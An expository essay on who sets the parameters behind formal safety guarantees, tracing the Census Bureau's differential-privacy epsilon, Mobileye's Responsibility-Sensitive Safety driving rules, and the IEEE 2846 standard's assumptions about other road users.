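The committee decided on 8 June 2021, and the Census Bureau (2021) announced the result the next day and described the comments it had received. Data users wanted more accurate figures for tribal areas, towns, race and ethnicity, and housing occupancy. They also complained of bias, because the errors differed between large and small places and between diverse and homogeneous ones. Every comment on the Bureau's list asked for better data, and the Bureau met several of these requests by raising epsilon. It refused to provide nearly perfect counts for individual blocks because, it said,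 no working system of protection could have done so.

Privacy researchers had favoured far smaller values. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the Bureau's project, quotes Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, as saying she tended to think of epsilon as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases as high as 1.1. It also quotes a 2017 remark that a value of 14 per day seemed "relatively pointless". But according to Judson and Feigenbaum, the Bureau's most vocal critics complained about lost accuracy.

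The demonstration data probably contributed to this imbalance. The Bureau made them by applying the new method to the 2010 census, so a mayor could see how far a town's count had moved from the published one, but the data did not show residents how much privacy they would lose with a larger epsilon. The Bureau's announcement describes no formal method for combining the preferences of different groups, of the kind researchers later tried for AI systems, so the committee had to weigh the comments by judgement.

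### How much protection 19.61 leaves

The Bureau had good reasons to accept a larger epsilon. States use these figures to redraw voting districts, and enforcing the Voting Rights Act depends on accurate counts by race. The Bureau's earlier method, swapping, had no such limit on disclosure and worked only if the details stayed secret, whereas the Bureau could publish the new system's code. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the Bureau's tests showed that data with a larger epsilon can still resist a privacy attack.

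The figure of 19.61 also makes the guarantee look weaker than it is. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) traced how the Bureau arrived at it in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. The Bureau tracked privacy loss in a different measure, converted the results for people and housing to epsilon separately, rounded them and added them. Combining the two results before converting them gives 17.44. The conversion itself understates the guarantee by much more, because a single epsilon describes the original guarantee poorly.

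Terada and colleagues therefore considered an attacker who has narrowed the database down to two versions that differ in a single record, and who uses the published counts to decide between them. The attacker accepts a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. JASON, a group of scientists the Bureau had commissioned to review the matter, calculated from the published epsilon that such an attacker could detect the record up to 99.9999997 per cent of the time. Terada and colleagues worked from the original guarantee and got a limit of 70 per cent, the same as for an epsilon of 4.25. An approximation of the actual noise, which matches earlier simulations, gives the attacker a success rate of 49 per cent.

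This is a substantial defence, since the noise is the same whichever number describes it. But under an epsilon of 1.1, near the top of Dwork's range, the attacker would succeed at most 3 per cent of the time. If the attacker accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the proved limit for the census rises to 95 per cent, although the approximation gives 74 per cent. The guarantee also does not cover some figures that the Bureau published without noise, such as state populations and the number of housing units in each block.

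An imprecise calculation of privacy loss may have worsened the dispute over accuracy. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) examines a more detailed set of tables from the same census and finds that the Bureau added more noise than its stated budget required, because it could calculate only an upper bound on the privacy loss. A more exact calculation would have allowed more accurate counts with the same privacy guarantee.

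In Dual_EC_DRBG, the important choice was hidden in *Q*, a constant that looked like any other string of digits. The proof appeared to protect everyone but gave no protection against a person who knew *e*. The Census Bureau published its choice and invited objections, which led to a weaker guarantee but let outsiders calculate how strong it was. JASON and Terada and colleagues could argue about what 19.61 meant because the Bureau had disclosed the settings behind it, but nobody could do the same for *Q*.

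### The ban on noise

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, rejected the method. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbids the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead prefer coarsening, or publishing less detail, for example by rounding counts or grouping ages. It may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data but does not change the published 2020 results.

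The committee had argued over the value of epsilon, but the department's decision removed epsilon altogether, because coarsening does not have one. If adding one person's record changes a rounded count from 10 to 20, the published 20 is certain with that record and impossible without it, and no finite epsilon allows that ratio of probabilities. Coarse tables may still protect people well, but this theorem does not apply to them.

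A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but gave no examples when asked. The public had no chance to comment before the order. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports that data users complained the order had also bypassed the expert review that usually precedes so large a change. In *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Population Association of America and four other bodies predicted less privacy, less usable data or both. The Data Foundation describes the order as a policy choice about acceptable risk as well as an instruction about methods. The decision to set epsilon at 19.61 was also such a choice, but the Bureau made it after five rounds of demonstration data.

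In August the Census Bureau (2026) could not give a release date for its main annual survey while it looked for methods that complied with the order. It announced a date only in October. The Bureau plans to publish demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, says that the redistricting data for 2030 will need a complete redesign. He expects most political mapmakers to find the coarsened figures unusable. A new administration could still revoke the order before the 2030 census.

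## Mobileye's driving rules and their open parameters, from 2017

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a safety proof and proposed that regulators set the numbers in it, whereas the Census Bureau set epsilon itself. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and proves that no collisions happen if all road users obey them. But someone must choose a response time and limits on braking and acceleration before the rules can be used to calculate a safe following distance.

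### Five rules

Mobileye's researchers started from tort law, under which people owe reasonable care to anyone their actions could harm. Courts work out what is reasonable one accident at a time. A car's software needs the answer in advance, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offered their own interpretation in five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is something others give you, so do not take it.
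4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

They turned these into mathematical definitions of a dangerous situation and of the *proper response*, which is what a car must do in such a situation. They wanted the definitions to agree with human judgement, let a car keep up with traffic and be easy to verify.

Mobileye chose the form of the rules partly to make the proof easy. An RSS car calculates how much it may accelerate with respect to each neighbour separately, then obeys the strictest limit. The rules don't require drivers to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. If they did, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and the proof would have to treat all the cars together.

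### The safe distance

The first rule is the simplest to formalise. For two cars driving the same way in one lane, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

*d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)*

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *v_r* and *v_f*, the current speeds of the rear and front cars
- *ρ*, the response time, which is the longest the rear car may take to start braking
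- *a_max*, the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that time
- *b_min*, the least the rear car will brake once it has reacted
- *b_max*, the hardest the front car will brake

*b_min* must be below *b_max*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term is the front car's stopping distance. The theorem assumes that the rear car knows both speeds and the gap. Mobileye handles sensing errors separately.

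When the gap shrinks to *d*, the rear car must make the proper response. It may do anything for up to *ρ* seconds except accelerate harder than *a_max*. It must then brake at *b_min* or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car may do anything except reverse or brake harder than *b_max*.

The proof that this prevents a collision has four steps:

1. Take the worst behaviour that the assumptions allow. The front car brakes at *b_max* immediately, while the rear car accelerates at *a_max* for the full response time and then brakes at only *b_min*.
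2. The front car now loses speed faster than the rear car. Once their speeds are equal, the rear car is the faster one from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.
3. The cars are apart at the start. They are also apart at the end if the original gap was larger than the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, which is *d*.
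4. A crash can happen only after the gap has fallen to *d*, and each time it does, the first three steps apply again. By induction, the rear car never hits the front one.

The second step fails if the rear car has the better brakes. Hasuo calls the condition *b_min* < *b_max* crucial, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention it only inside the proof. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4. The formula gives a gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well behind the front car. But the rear car gains about 0.7 metres on the front car within the first second, so they collide if they start bumper to bumper. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this omission in the original analysis and added a term to the formula to cover it.

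Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to check the rule for cars in one lane, with the missing condition written into the theorem. They also proved that the distance is minimal, meaning that if the rear car starts any closer, some behaviour the assumptions allow ends in a crash. The formula therefore has no built-in margin, and any extra caution has to come from the values chosen for its parameters.

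Proving that a whole self-driving system obeys the rules is much harder, because its machine-learned components are difficult to analyse. In a design Hasuo describes, a complex planner drives the car most of the time while a simple checker calculates the safe distance. If the planner is about to break a rule, the checker hands control to an equally simple program that makes the proper response. Engineers then need to prove only that the checker and this program are correct. But they need a rule for every kind of situation, and Hasuo expects a comprehensive set to take an enormous effort.

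### One theorem, four gaps

Hasuo uses sample values from a 2020 study of car-following by Xu, Wang and Wu: *ρ* = 0.3 seconds, and *a_max* = 2, *b_min* = 4 and *b_max* = 8 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, the rear car covers 9.1 metres before it reacts and 117.0 metres while braking, and the front car covers 56.3 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 70 metres. The earlier example gave 65 metres because it left out the acceleration. The table shows the effect of changing one value. The time headway is the gap divided by the speed, and the last column assumes a steady stream of cars five metres long.

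| Values | Gap | Time headway | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample values | 70 m | 2.3 s | 1,440 |
| *ρ* = 1 s | 103 m | 3.4 s | 1,000 |
| *b_max* = 10 m/s² | 81 m | 2.7 s | 1,250 |
| *b_min* = 6 m/s² | 31 m | 1.0 s | 3,000 |

The same theorem guarantees safety in every row. A car with the last set of values would follow the car ahead at half the distance set by the two-second rule that human drivers learn. A car with a response time of one second would leave a gap that other drivers would constantly move into. The manufacturers of both cars could truthfully say that their car obeys RSS and that they have a proof.

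The largest change comes from *b_min*, which concerns the rear car's own behaviour. Hasuo reads it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, whereas Koopman and colleagues read it as the least the brakes can achieve. A developer who moves from the first reading to the second can close much of the gap without improving the car. Its passengers then face harder braking in an emergency, and the driver behind them has less time to stop.

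The other braking limit, *b_max*, depends on cars that the developer did not build. In a presentation for NIST, *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Weast, Mobileye's vice-president for automated vehicle standards, asked what *b_max* should be and listed braking rates for six models, calculated from published stopping distances. The rates ranged from 8.19 metres per second squared for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, so all six cars can brake harder than the sample value of 8. Using the Porsche's figure increases the safe gap to 90 metres. The rear car would have to keep that gap behind every car, because it usually cannot know how hard the car in front can brake.

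### Mobileye's case to regulators

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this problem. A low *b_max* would fail more often, and a high one would make the car drive very defensively. They therefore concluded that regulation should set the parameters to "reasonable values", since these determine what drivers may assume about one another. The values could differ between robotic and human drivers, and between dry roads and ice. The researchers urged the industry to discuss them with regulators early.

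Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argued that testing could not replace a formal model. They thought society would want automated cars to be a thousand times safer than human driving, which causes about one death per million hours. To demonstrate that statistically, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. The target of one death per billion hours was their own estimate, based on figures for airbags and aircraft, so they had also chosen a level of acceptable risk before any regulator was involved.

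Mobileye now holds, in its current account of its safety methods, that regulation must formally define "reasonable risk" for driving decisions. Whether the sensors missed a car is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about whether a car should have yielded at a junction. A car that drove slowly enough on a residential street to stop for any child who might ride out on an electric bike would block traffic, so some risk has to be accepted. Speed limits already define part of what counts as reasonable risk, and Mobileye wants regulators in each territory to define the rest by setting the parameters of RSS.

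Regulators would then choose the values in a formula that Mobileye had written. A regulator could decide whether *b_max* should be 8 or 10, but would find it much harder, within this framework, to decide that a driver should also watch for signs that the car ahead is about to brake, or leave more room for a learner. Still, Mobileye was more open about the choice than Boeing or the NRC. It published the formula, named the quantities that someone had to choose and explained what would happen if a value were too high or too low.

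### Who is to blame

RSS uses the same definitions to assign blame. A road user who failed to make the proper response is responsible for the crash. Conversely, Hasuo writes, a vehicle that respects the rules is not responsible for an accident. Manufacturers want a clear boundary because uncertain liability exposes them to claims they cannot predict and may discourage them from putting automated cars on the road.

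The chosen values can therefore determine who is at fault. Suppose an automated lorry that can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared is 70 metres behind a Jeep Cherokee, and both are travelling at 30 metres per second. The Jeep's driver brakes at 9.67 metres per second squared, the figure on Weast's list. The lorry reacts after 0.3 seconds, but it needs a gap of about 75 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the Jeep. If the regulator has set *b_max* at 8, the lorry kept its distance and the Jeep braked harder than the rules allow. The Jeep's driver is then to blame, though they may have been braking for a child and have probably never heard of *b_max*. If *b_max* is 10, the lorry should have stayed 81 metres back and is at fault. Under the fifth rule, a lorry with better brakes would have had to use them to avoid the crash.

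Such assumptions also cover pedestrians. An automated car with a green light may assume that someone waiting at a red one will stay on the pavement, so it may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible.

In some crashes nobody is clearly responsible. For example, a car on a motorway may assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the car behind may hit that vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the car behind to leave enough room for this, which would mean a gap of at least 45 metres at 30 metres per second, even with strong brakes. They rejected the idea because motorway drivers often leave much smaller gaps. By that standard, the 70-metre gap that follows from the sample values would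 also be too cautious.

Critics suspected that the rules served mainly to protect manufacturers from liability. Mobileye's chief executive called this a misunderstanding in his reply, *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017). An RSS car with a green light must still brake for a vehicle that is blocking the junction, and it may cross a solid line to escape a crash. Mobileye had also compared its rules with 37 types of crash identified by the US road safety regulator, which covered 99.4 per cent of a sample of six million crashes. Shashua reported no case in which the rules assigned blame to someone who, by common sense, was not at fault. This comparison supports the form of the rules more than any particular values, because people can tell by common sense that a driver who follows too closely is to blame, but not whether 70 metres is too close at motorway speed.

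Mobileye aims for zero failures in its driving decisions, but it counts only accidents that the car causes as failures. The assumptions help determine which accidents count as caused by the car.

### What a supplier gains from a standard

Mobileye asked other companies to adopt its model, RSS, as the starting point for a standard, according to CTech's *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* (March 2019). Weast presented RSS to regulators as an "objective, technology neutral, performance benchmark". Intel, Mobileye's parent company, released free software that implements some of the rules.

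Mobileye stood to benefit in several ways if RSS became the standard. It was already running RSS in its test cars, so it would have had little to change, while competitors might have had to redesign their systems around Mobileye's definitions. Clearer liability would make automated cars easier to sell. A standard for driving decisions would also shift attention away from sensor counts and test miles, which Shashua dismissed as a poor guide to safety. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) declared that the safety of automated vehicles should not be proprietary, but also said that the company had obtained intellectual property rights to protect its investment in RSS. Rivals could reasonably worry that they might need Mobileye's permission to comply.

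The model spread quickly in China. By March 2019, the technology company Baidu and the French car-parts supplier Valeo had publicly adopted it. A Chinese industry body, the China ITS Industry Alliance, had also approved a working group to standardise it. According to Mobileye's web page on RSS, the alliance then approved a first standard, numbered 0116-2019. The standard bases its definitions of the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response on RSS. Supporters also promoted the model during work on IEEE 2846, an international standard on assumptions about other road users.

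Nvidia, which makes chips and software for automated cars, published its own model that month. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced the five rules with one principle, that everyone should start a safety procedure, such as firm braking, before it is too late. A car's "claim" at any moment is all the places and times it could occupy while braking, from the gentlest braking the procedure permits to the hardest possible. The claim does not grow while the car follows the procedure, so if all cars start it before their claims overlap, the claims never overlap and the cars never collide.

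Mobileye accused Nvidia of copying RSS and changing the vocabulary. It also complained that nobody could evaluate Nvidia's model because Nvidia had not fully specified the safety procedure. Nvidia's chief executive replied that the companies had the same goal but different approaches. The models closely resemble each other but treat two assumptions differently. Nistér and colleagues expect the limit on braking to be what is physically feasible, whereas Mobileye's researchers allow a lower limit that regulators consider reasonable. Nistér and colleagues would also leave response time out of the standard. The standard would specify when a car must start to brake, which an outsider can observe, and each manufacturer would add whatever margin its own delays require. A regulator would then not need to choose *ρ*, but would still have to choose the other limits.

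### Ice, slopes and worn brakes

Koopman and two colleagues, including Weast, wrote the most detailed early criticism of the parameters. Intel paid for the work, which was part of a joint project to validate RSS. The three accepted the physics but doubted that anyone could state bounds on braking that would always hold.

How hard a car can brake depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. Some tyre materials grip so well that a proof cannot limit the front car's braking without also restricting which tyres people may fit. The front car may also have upgraded brakes. The rear car may brake worse than expected because its brakes are hot, wet or worn. Downhill slopes reduce braking, and so do bends, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn. Conditions can also change while the cars are stopping. In snow, the front car may brake on a strip that traffic has cleared while the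 car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for 42 combinations of braking ranges, with both cars travelling at 25 metres per second and a response time of half a second. If both cars have good brakes on a good surface, 40 metres can be enough. If the rear car is on ice and the front car is not, the gap is 695 metres. The longest gap is 727 metres, for a front car with no upper limit on its braking. A manufacturer that assumed the worst everywhere would have to leave more than half a kilometre between cars, even on a dry day.

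Koopman and colleagues say that choosing a milder limit that is usually true "simply buries the problem". They also decided against putting probability distributions into the formula, because that would give up much of the benefit of having a proof.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested different values for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues developed this into a system that divides driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry road or icy hills, each with its own bounds and safe distance. The car uses its sensors, weather reports and prior expectations to choose the set that fits its surroundings. Near freezing, for example, it would allow for ice on a bridge before detecting any. The proof holds within each set, and the only uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one.

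They admit that this moves the uncertainty around to some extent. The assumption that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² becomes the assumption that the automated car has correctly recognised a dry road. But the second assumption is easier to check, because engineers can build a physical test for each set of conditions and the car can keep checking whether conditions have changed. Strauss and Mitsch offer another kind of check, a runtime monitor that warns when the cars' behaviour departs from the model in the proof. Their model leaves out tyre friction, and including it would have made the proof harder.

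A regulator would find the divided system harder to supervise. Instead of one value for *b_max*, the regulator would have to examine dozens of bounds, as well as the boundaries between the sets and the rules for switching between sets. In practice, the developer would probably choose most of these.

### A developer chooses the response time

One recent experiment shows how a developer may fill in such a value. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026), from Ulm University, describes a car that can send some of its computing to a nearby server over a 5G network. This saves energy and computing power on board but makes the car slower to react, so the researchers wanted it to use the server only when the gap ahead was safe for the longer response time.

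They first measured both response times in a simulator by making an object suddenly appear in front of the car and timing the car's reaction. After 500 runs they chose the 0.99 quantile, the value that 99 per cent of the times did not exceed. This gave 0.319 seconds when the car did its own computing and 0.450 when it used the server. At 30 metres per second, with the sample braking values, the difference adds about 6 metres to the safe gap.

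If the gap became too short for the slower system, the car prepared to take over the planning itself, which cut the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds. In simulation, the car spent less time in dangerous situations while using the server than with two earlier methods, though it also used the server less. For road tests, Dehler and colleagues added 0.3 seconds to both response times to make critical situations easier to create. They acknowledge that the resulting values did not represent the real car's response time.

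The theorem treats the response time *ρ* as a maximum, but Dehler and colleagues say they expect their system to exceed their chosen value once every ten seconds on average. They consider this acceptable because the system repeats its calculations about ten times a second, so the next one follows a tenth of a second later and will very probably be on time. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, and they explain it more openly than Boeing explained its four seconds. But at 30 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second can add almost 5 metres to the gap the car needs, and the proof does not cover a car without that extra distance.

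The estimate also depends on very few observations, since at most about five of the 500 runs can lie above the 0.99 quantile. The argument about the next calculation works only if slow calculations are isolated. Dehler and colleagues mention that dense traffic can slow such systems down, so slow calculations may come one after another when the most vehicles surround the car.

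## The IEEE standard on assumptions about other road users, 2019 to 2025

Mobileye wanted a standard based on its driving rules, and in December 2019 its parent company, Intel, won approval for a project to write one. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, put Jack Weast of Intel and Mobileye in charge. The standard it published in April 2022, IEEE 2846, lists quantities for which a developer must assume a limit, such as how hard the car in front may brake. However, it does not tell an automated car how to drive, and other people have to choose the limits.

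### From a formal model to a list

The project's original title was *A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making*. According to CDRinfo's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safety Considerations* (2019), its purpose was to define "a parameterized formal model" so that industry and government could agree on what it means to drive safely. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that the group would start from RSS and aimed to publish a first version within a year. Mobileye described the project as part of RSS's progress into international standards.

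The group first met on 30 January 2020, at an Intel campus in San Jose. The agenda listed three rival models: RSS, Nvidia's Safety Force Field, and Rulebook, a system of ranked driving rules from the self-driving company nuTonomy (IEEE, 2020). Nine organisations committed to take part, including Intel, Nvidia, Baidu and Qualcomm, according to the minutes (IEEE, 2020). Waymo, which develops automated taxis, was undecided. Intel declared patents on RSS, and Nvidia declared pending patents on its own model. Both promised IEEE a letter of assurance, in which a patent holder states whether and how it will license its invention to users of the standard.

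Someone at the meeting, not named in the minutes, proposed that the group agree on "reasonable assumptions and parameters" outside any one formal model, because nearly all such models need them. The group asked five people to narrow the project's scope, including Weast, Kevin Gay of Uber, Qi Hommes of Waymo, and Philip Koopman. Koopman and Weast had shown in 2019 how much the safe gap between cars depends on the assumed braking limits.

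By June the project had a new title, *Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior*. IEEE (2020) described the new scope as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions, ways to verify that a model conforms, and one example model. In the draft, the group then replaced the example model with a section on attributes it had found in several existing models (IEEE, 2021). A separate white paper from IEEE (2023) showed how several models use the assumptions.

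A neutral list spared the group from choosing between two competing companies' patented models. It may also have made it easier for Waymo to join, since Waymo could conform without adopting either model. Hommes became vice-chair in the first half of 2020. Avoiding that choice and making it easier for Waymo to join are plausible motives, but the minutes give only the technical reason that nearly all models need such assumptions.

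Some of RSS remains in the list of common attributes. A model with these attributes defines hazardous situations and proper responses, and distinguishes the road user who initiates a conflict from the one who responds. These terms are close to Mobileye's, but the list is only guidance, so a developer can ignore it.

The group openly dropped the formal model, but it is less clear when it stopped trying to agree on parameters. In *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (July 2020), Weast still told an industry audience that industry and government "must align" on the assumptions. His examples, the maximum braking of a leading car and the maximum speed of a pedestrian hidden from view, both require numerical values.

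### Members, ballots and chairs

The group's members are organisations rather than individuals. Weast counted more than 25 in July 2020, including carmakers, suppliers, universities and government bodies. NIST and the automated-vehicle companies Aurora and Nuro joined later that year. Five task forces wrote the first draft, and the members commented on it. They then spent a week in online meetings resolving the comments and producing a second draft.

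IEEE planned to ballot the standard in the second quarter of 2021 and hold a 60-day public review at the same time. But on 18 January 2022 the draft was still in a ten-day recirculation, in which balloters reconsider a draft after changes or unresolved objections, according to an overview by IEEE (2022). IEEE's board approved the standard on 24 March, and IEEE (2022) published it on 22 April. IEEE dates the project's authorisation to 23 February 2022, more than two years after work began, which suggests that the group revised its official scope again shortly before approval.

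Weast stepped down by June 2022 to take another position at Intel, and IEEE (2022) named Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair. By January 2023 Gay was chair and Favaro vice-chair, according to IEEE (2023). When IEEE (2026) reported on the group's work in May 2026, Favaro was leading it again as interim chair. It had eight voting members, all companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Neither Intel nor Mobileye was among them. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attended as observers, but nobody voted on behalf of the pedestrians and cyclists whose behaviour the standard describes.

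IEEE's public record of the negotiation includes minutes for only the first meeting, along with status reports and presentations. It includes no drafts, comments or ballot results, so outsiders cannot tell who supported or opposed including numbers in the standard, or what led to the recirculation. GAO's auditors could at least read the drafts and votes behind the NRC's secret number, but an industry committee has no equivalent of GAO.

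### Seven situations and seven quantities

Technical standards usually have a normative part, which users must follow to claim conformity, and an informative part, which offers guidance. The normative part of IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions. Its overview presents seven driving situations, each with limits on the behaviour of other road users. The table gives examples.

| Situation of the automated car | Examples of what it must assume a limit on |
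|---|---|
| Following another road user | How hard that road user brakes |
| Driving beside others | Their sideways speed and acceleration, and response time |
| Driving with one road user ahead and one behind | The acceleration, minimum braking and response time of the one behind |
| Approaching someone who is crossing the road | Their speed, how fast they change direction, and response time |
| Crossing the path of oncoming traffic, for example to overtake | Others' acceleration, minimum braking and drift within the lane |
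| Crossing a junction with a clear view | Others' maximum and minimum braking, change of direction and response time |
| Crossing a junction with road users hidden from view | Their acceleration, maximum braking and change of direction |

The group derived the limits step by step. It described a situation and listed the kinds of road user in it, such as pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. For each kind it went through seven quantities: speed, acceleration, deceleration, heading, rate of change of heading, drift within a lane, and response time. It kept a quantity if it applied in that situation and mattered for safety, and then wrote an assumption about it. When one car follows another, only the front car's braking matters, so the assumption is

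*β*_lon(*t*) ≤ *β*_max

Here *β*_lon(*t*) is the front car's deceleration along the road at time *t*, and *β*_max is the hardest braking the automated car has to expect, called *b_max* in RSS.

The automated car must also assume that a driver behind it will accelerate no harder than *α*_max, brake at no less than *β*_min and react within *ρ*_max. In IEEE 2846, *ρ* here is the other driver's response time, whereas in the RSS formula for a safe distance it is the automated car's own, which its developer can measure and improve.

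The overview gives all these limits as symbols, with no numbers. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the standard as a minimum set of assumptions about motion that regulators or manufacturers need to refine. According to the paper, the standard does not specify how the assumptions should depend on where a car operates and how its makers intend it to behave.

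The standard's definition of "reasonably foreseeable" does not supply the numbers either, because it sets no threshold for how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it. Behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". An emergency stop at 10 metres per second squared and a drunk person walking into traffic both have measurable rates. Taken literally, the definition includes any behaviour that appears in a long enough recording.

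The informative part describes ways to check that a model uses the assumptions, including formal proof, simulation and road tests, but sets no pass-or-fail criteria. The working group's home page, IEEE's *WG*, also lists prediction and perception errors as outside the standard's scope. A car could therefore use all the required assumptions about pedestrians and still hit one it had misidentified as a signpost. IEEE states that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios".

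Dropping the formal model also meant losing its theorem, which depends on RSS governing a car's behaviour as well as its assumptions. IEEE 2846 covers only the assumptions. An automated car might keep a gap that is safe if the car in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, while the car in front is another automated car that brakes at 10. Both cars may conform to the standard and still collide. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) also criticises the standard for not guaranteeing that conforming vehicles are safe around one another.

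### How fast a pedestrian may run

To help developers find values, the group published *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), a survey of 30 technical documents on how people and vehicles move. The pedestrian speeds it found range from an average of 1.5 metres per second to a maximum of 12.4, and the value a developer chooses greatly affects how a car can drive.

An automated car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian standing beside the road needs about 16 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Once it is closer than that to the line where the pedestrian would cross, it can't stop in time and has to get past before the pedestrian steps into its path. From that point, a 5-metre-long car must travel 21 metres to clear the line, which takes about 1.5 seconds. The car can therefore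 keep its speed only if the pedestrian is too far away to reach its path in that time.

| Assumed maximum speed | Where the figure comes from | Distance at which the car can keep its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Average at a crosswalk without signals | 2.3 m |
| 1.8 m/s | Fastest walker in a laboratory | 2.8 m |
| 4.0 m/s | Fastest jogger in a laboratory | 6.1 m |
| 4.6 m/s | Fastest jaywalker in one study of a junction | 7.0 m |
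| 12.4 m/s | Fastest running speed listed for jaywalkers | 19 m |

The highest figure is about the top speed Usain Bolt reached when he set the 100-metre world record. A car that allowed for it would have to slow down for anyone within 19 metres of its path, which in a city means almost all the time. A car that assumed 1.5 metres per second could pass someone 2.5 metres away without slowing down. But 1.5 metres per second is an average, so many people walk faster, and a jogger could reach the car's path from that distance in little more than half a second.

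The reviewed studies cannot settle which assumptions to choose. Some measured volunteers in a laboratory, while others used observations of people at junctions. Some report averages and others report maxima, which tend to rise with the number of people observed. The group also found gaps in the research for some regions and some kinds of vulnerable road user. Even perfect data would not determine whether a car should slow down for everyone who might sprint into the road, or only for those who might walk into it. That depends on how much delay people will accept to protect someone who runs, and the answer may differ between a school and an industrial estate.

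### Limits from three hours of traffic

Values can also come from recordings of real traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to a drone recording of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit was 50 kilometres per hour. The recording, almost three hours long, contained 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one and looked for four of the standard's situations, adapted to the site. The most extreme value it found for each quantity became the limit.

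Among 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2.0 metres per second squared. Ordinary cars can brake at least four times as hard, but apparently no driver in front needed to during those three hours. At 50 kilometres per hour, Mobileye's formula with its sample values requires a gap of about 18 metres. If a developer used the observed limit of 2.0 as *b_max*, the formula would give a gap of zero, and its proof would no longer apply because the rear car would be assumed to have better brakes than the front car.

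The method has the opposite problem with minimum braking. The lowest deceleration that Certad and colleagues recorded for a following vehicle was 0.0001 metres per second squared. If this were the limit, the automated car would have to assume that the driver behind would barely brake. But a developer needs to know how hard that driver would brake in an emergency, and gentle braking in ordinary traffic is poor evidence of that.

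Some limits are even less plausible. In 73 cases of a car driving beside a cyclist, the maximum sideways speed was zero, which would let a car pass at any distance, however small. The same table records cyclists drifting by up to 0.66 metres, so the zero cannot be literally true. In 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing the road, the fastest speed was 8.24 metres per second, almost twice that of the fastest jaywalker in the junction study and five times the average at a crosswalk.

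Certad and colleagues warn that their results for pedestrians in front of or behind a car, which come from two or three cases, may not be representative. Their work shows that a developer can follow the standard's method from start to finish and get traceable numbers, and how much those numbers depend on the site, the length of the recording and the rule for turning observations into a limit. A longer recording would almost certainly have included harder braking, and a developer who used the 99th percentile instead of the maximum would have got lower limits from the same three hours of recording. Certad and colleagues left out response times, partly because the recording did not contain the information needed to measure them.

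### Guidance on choosing values

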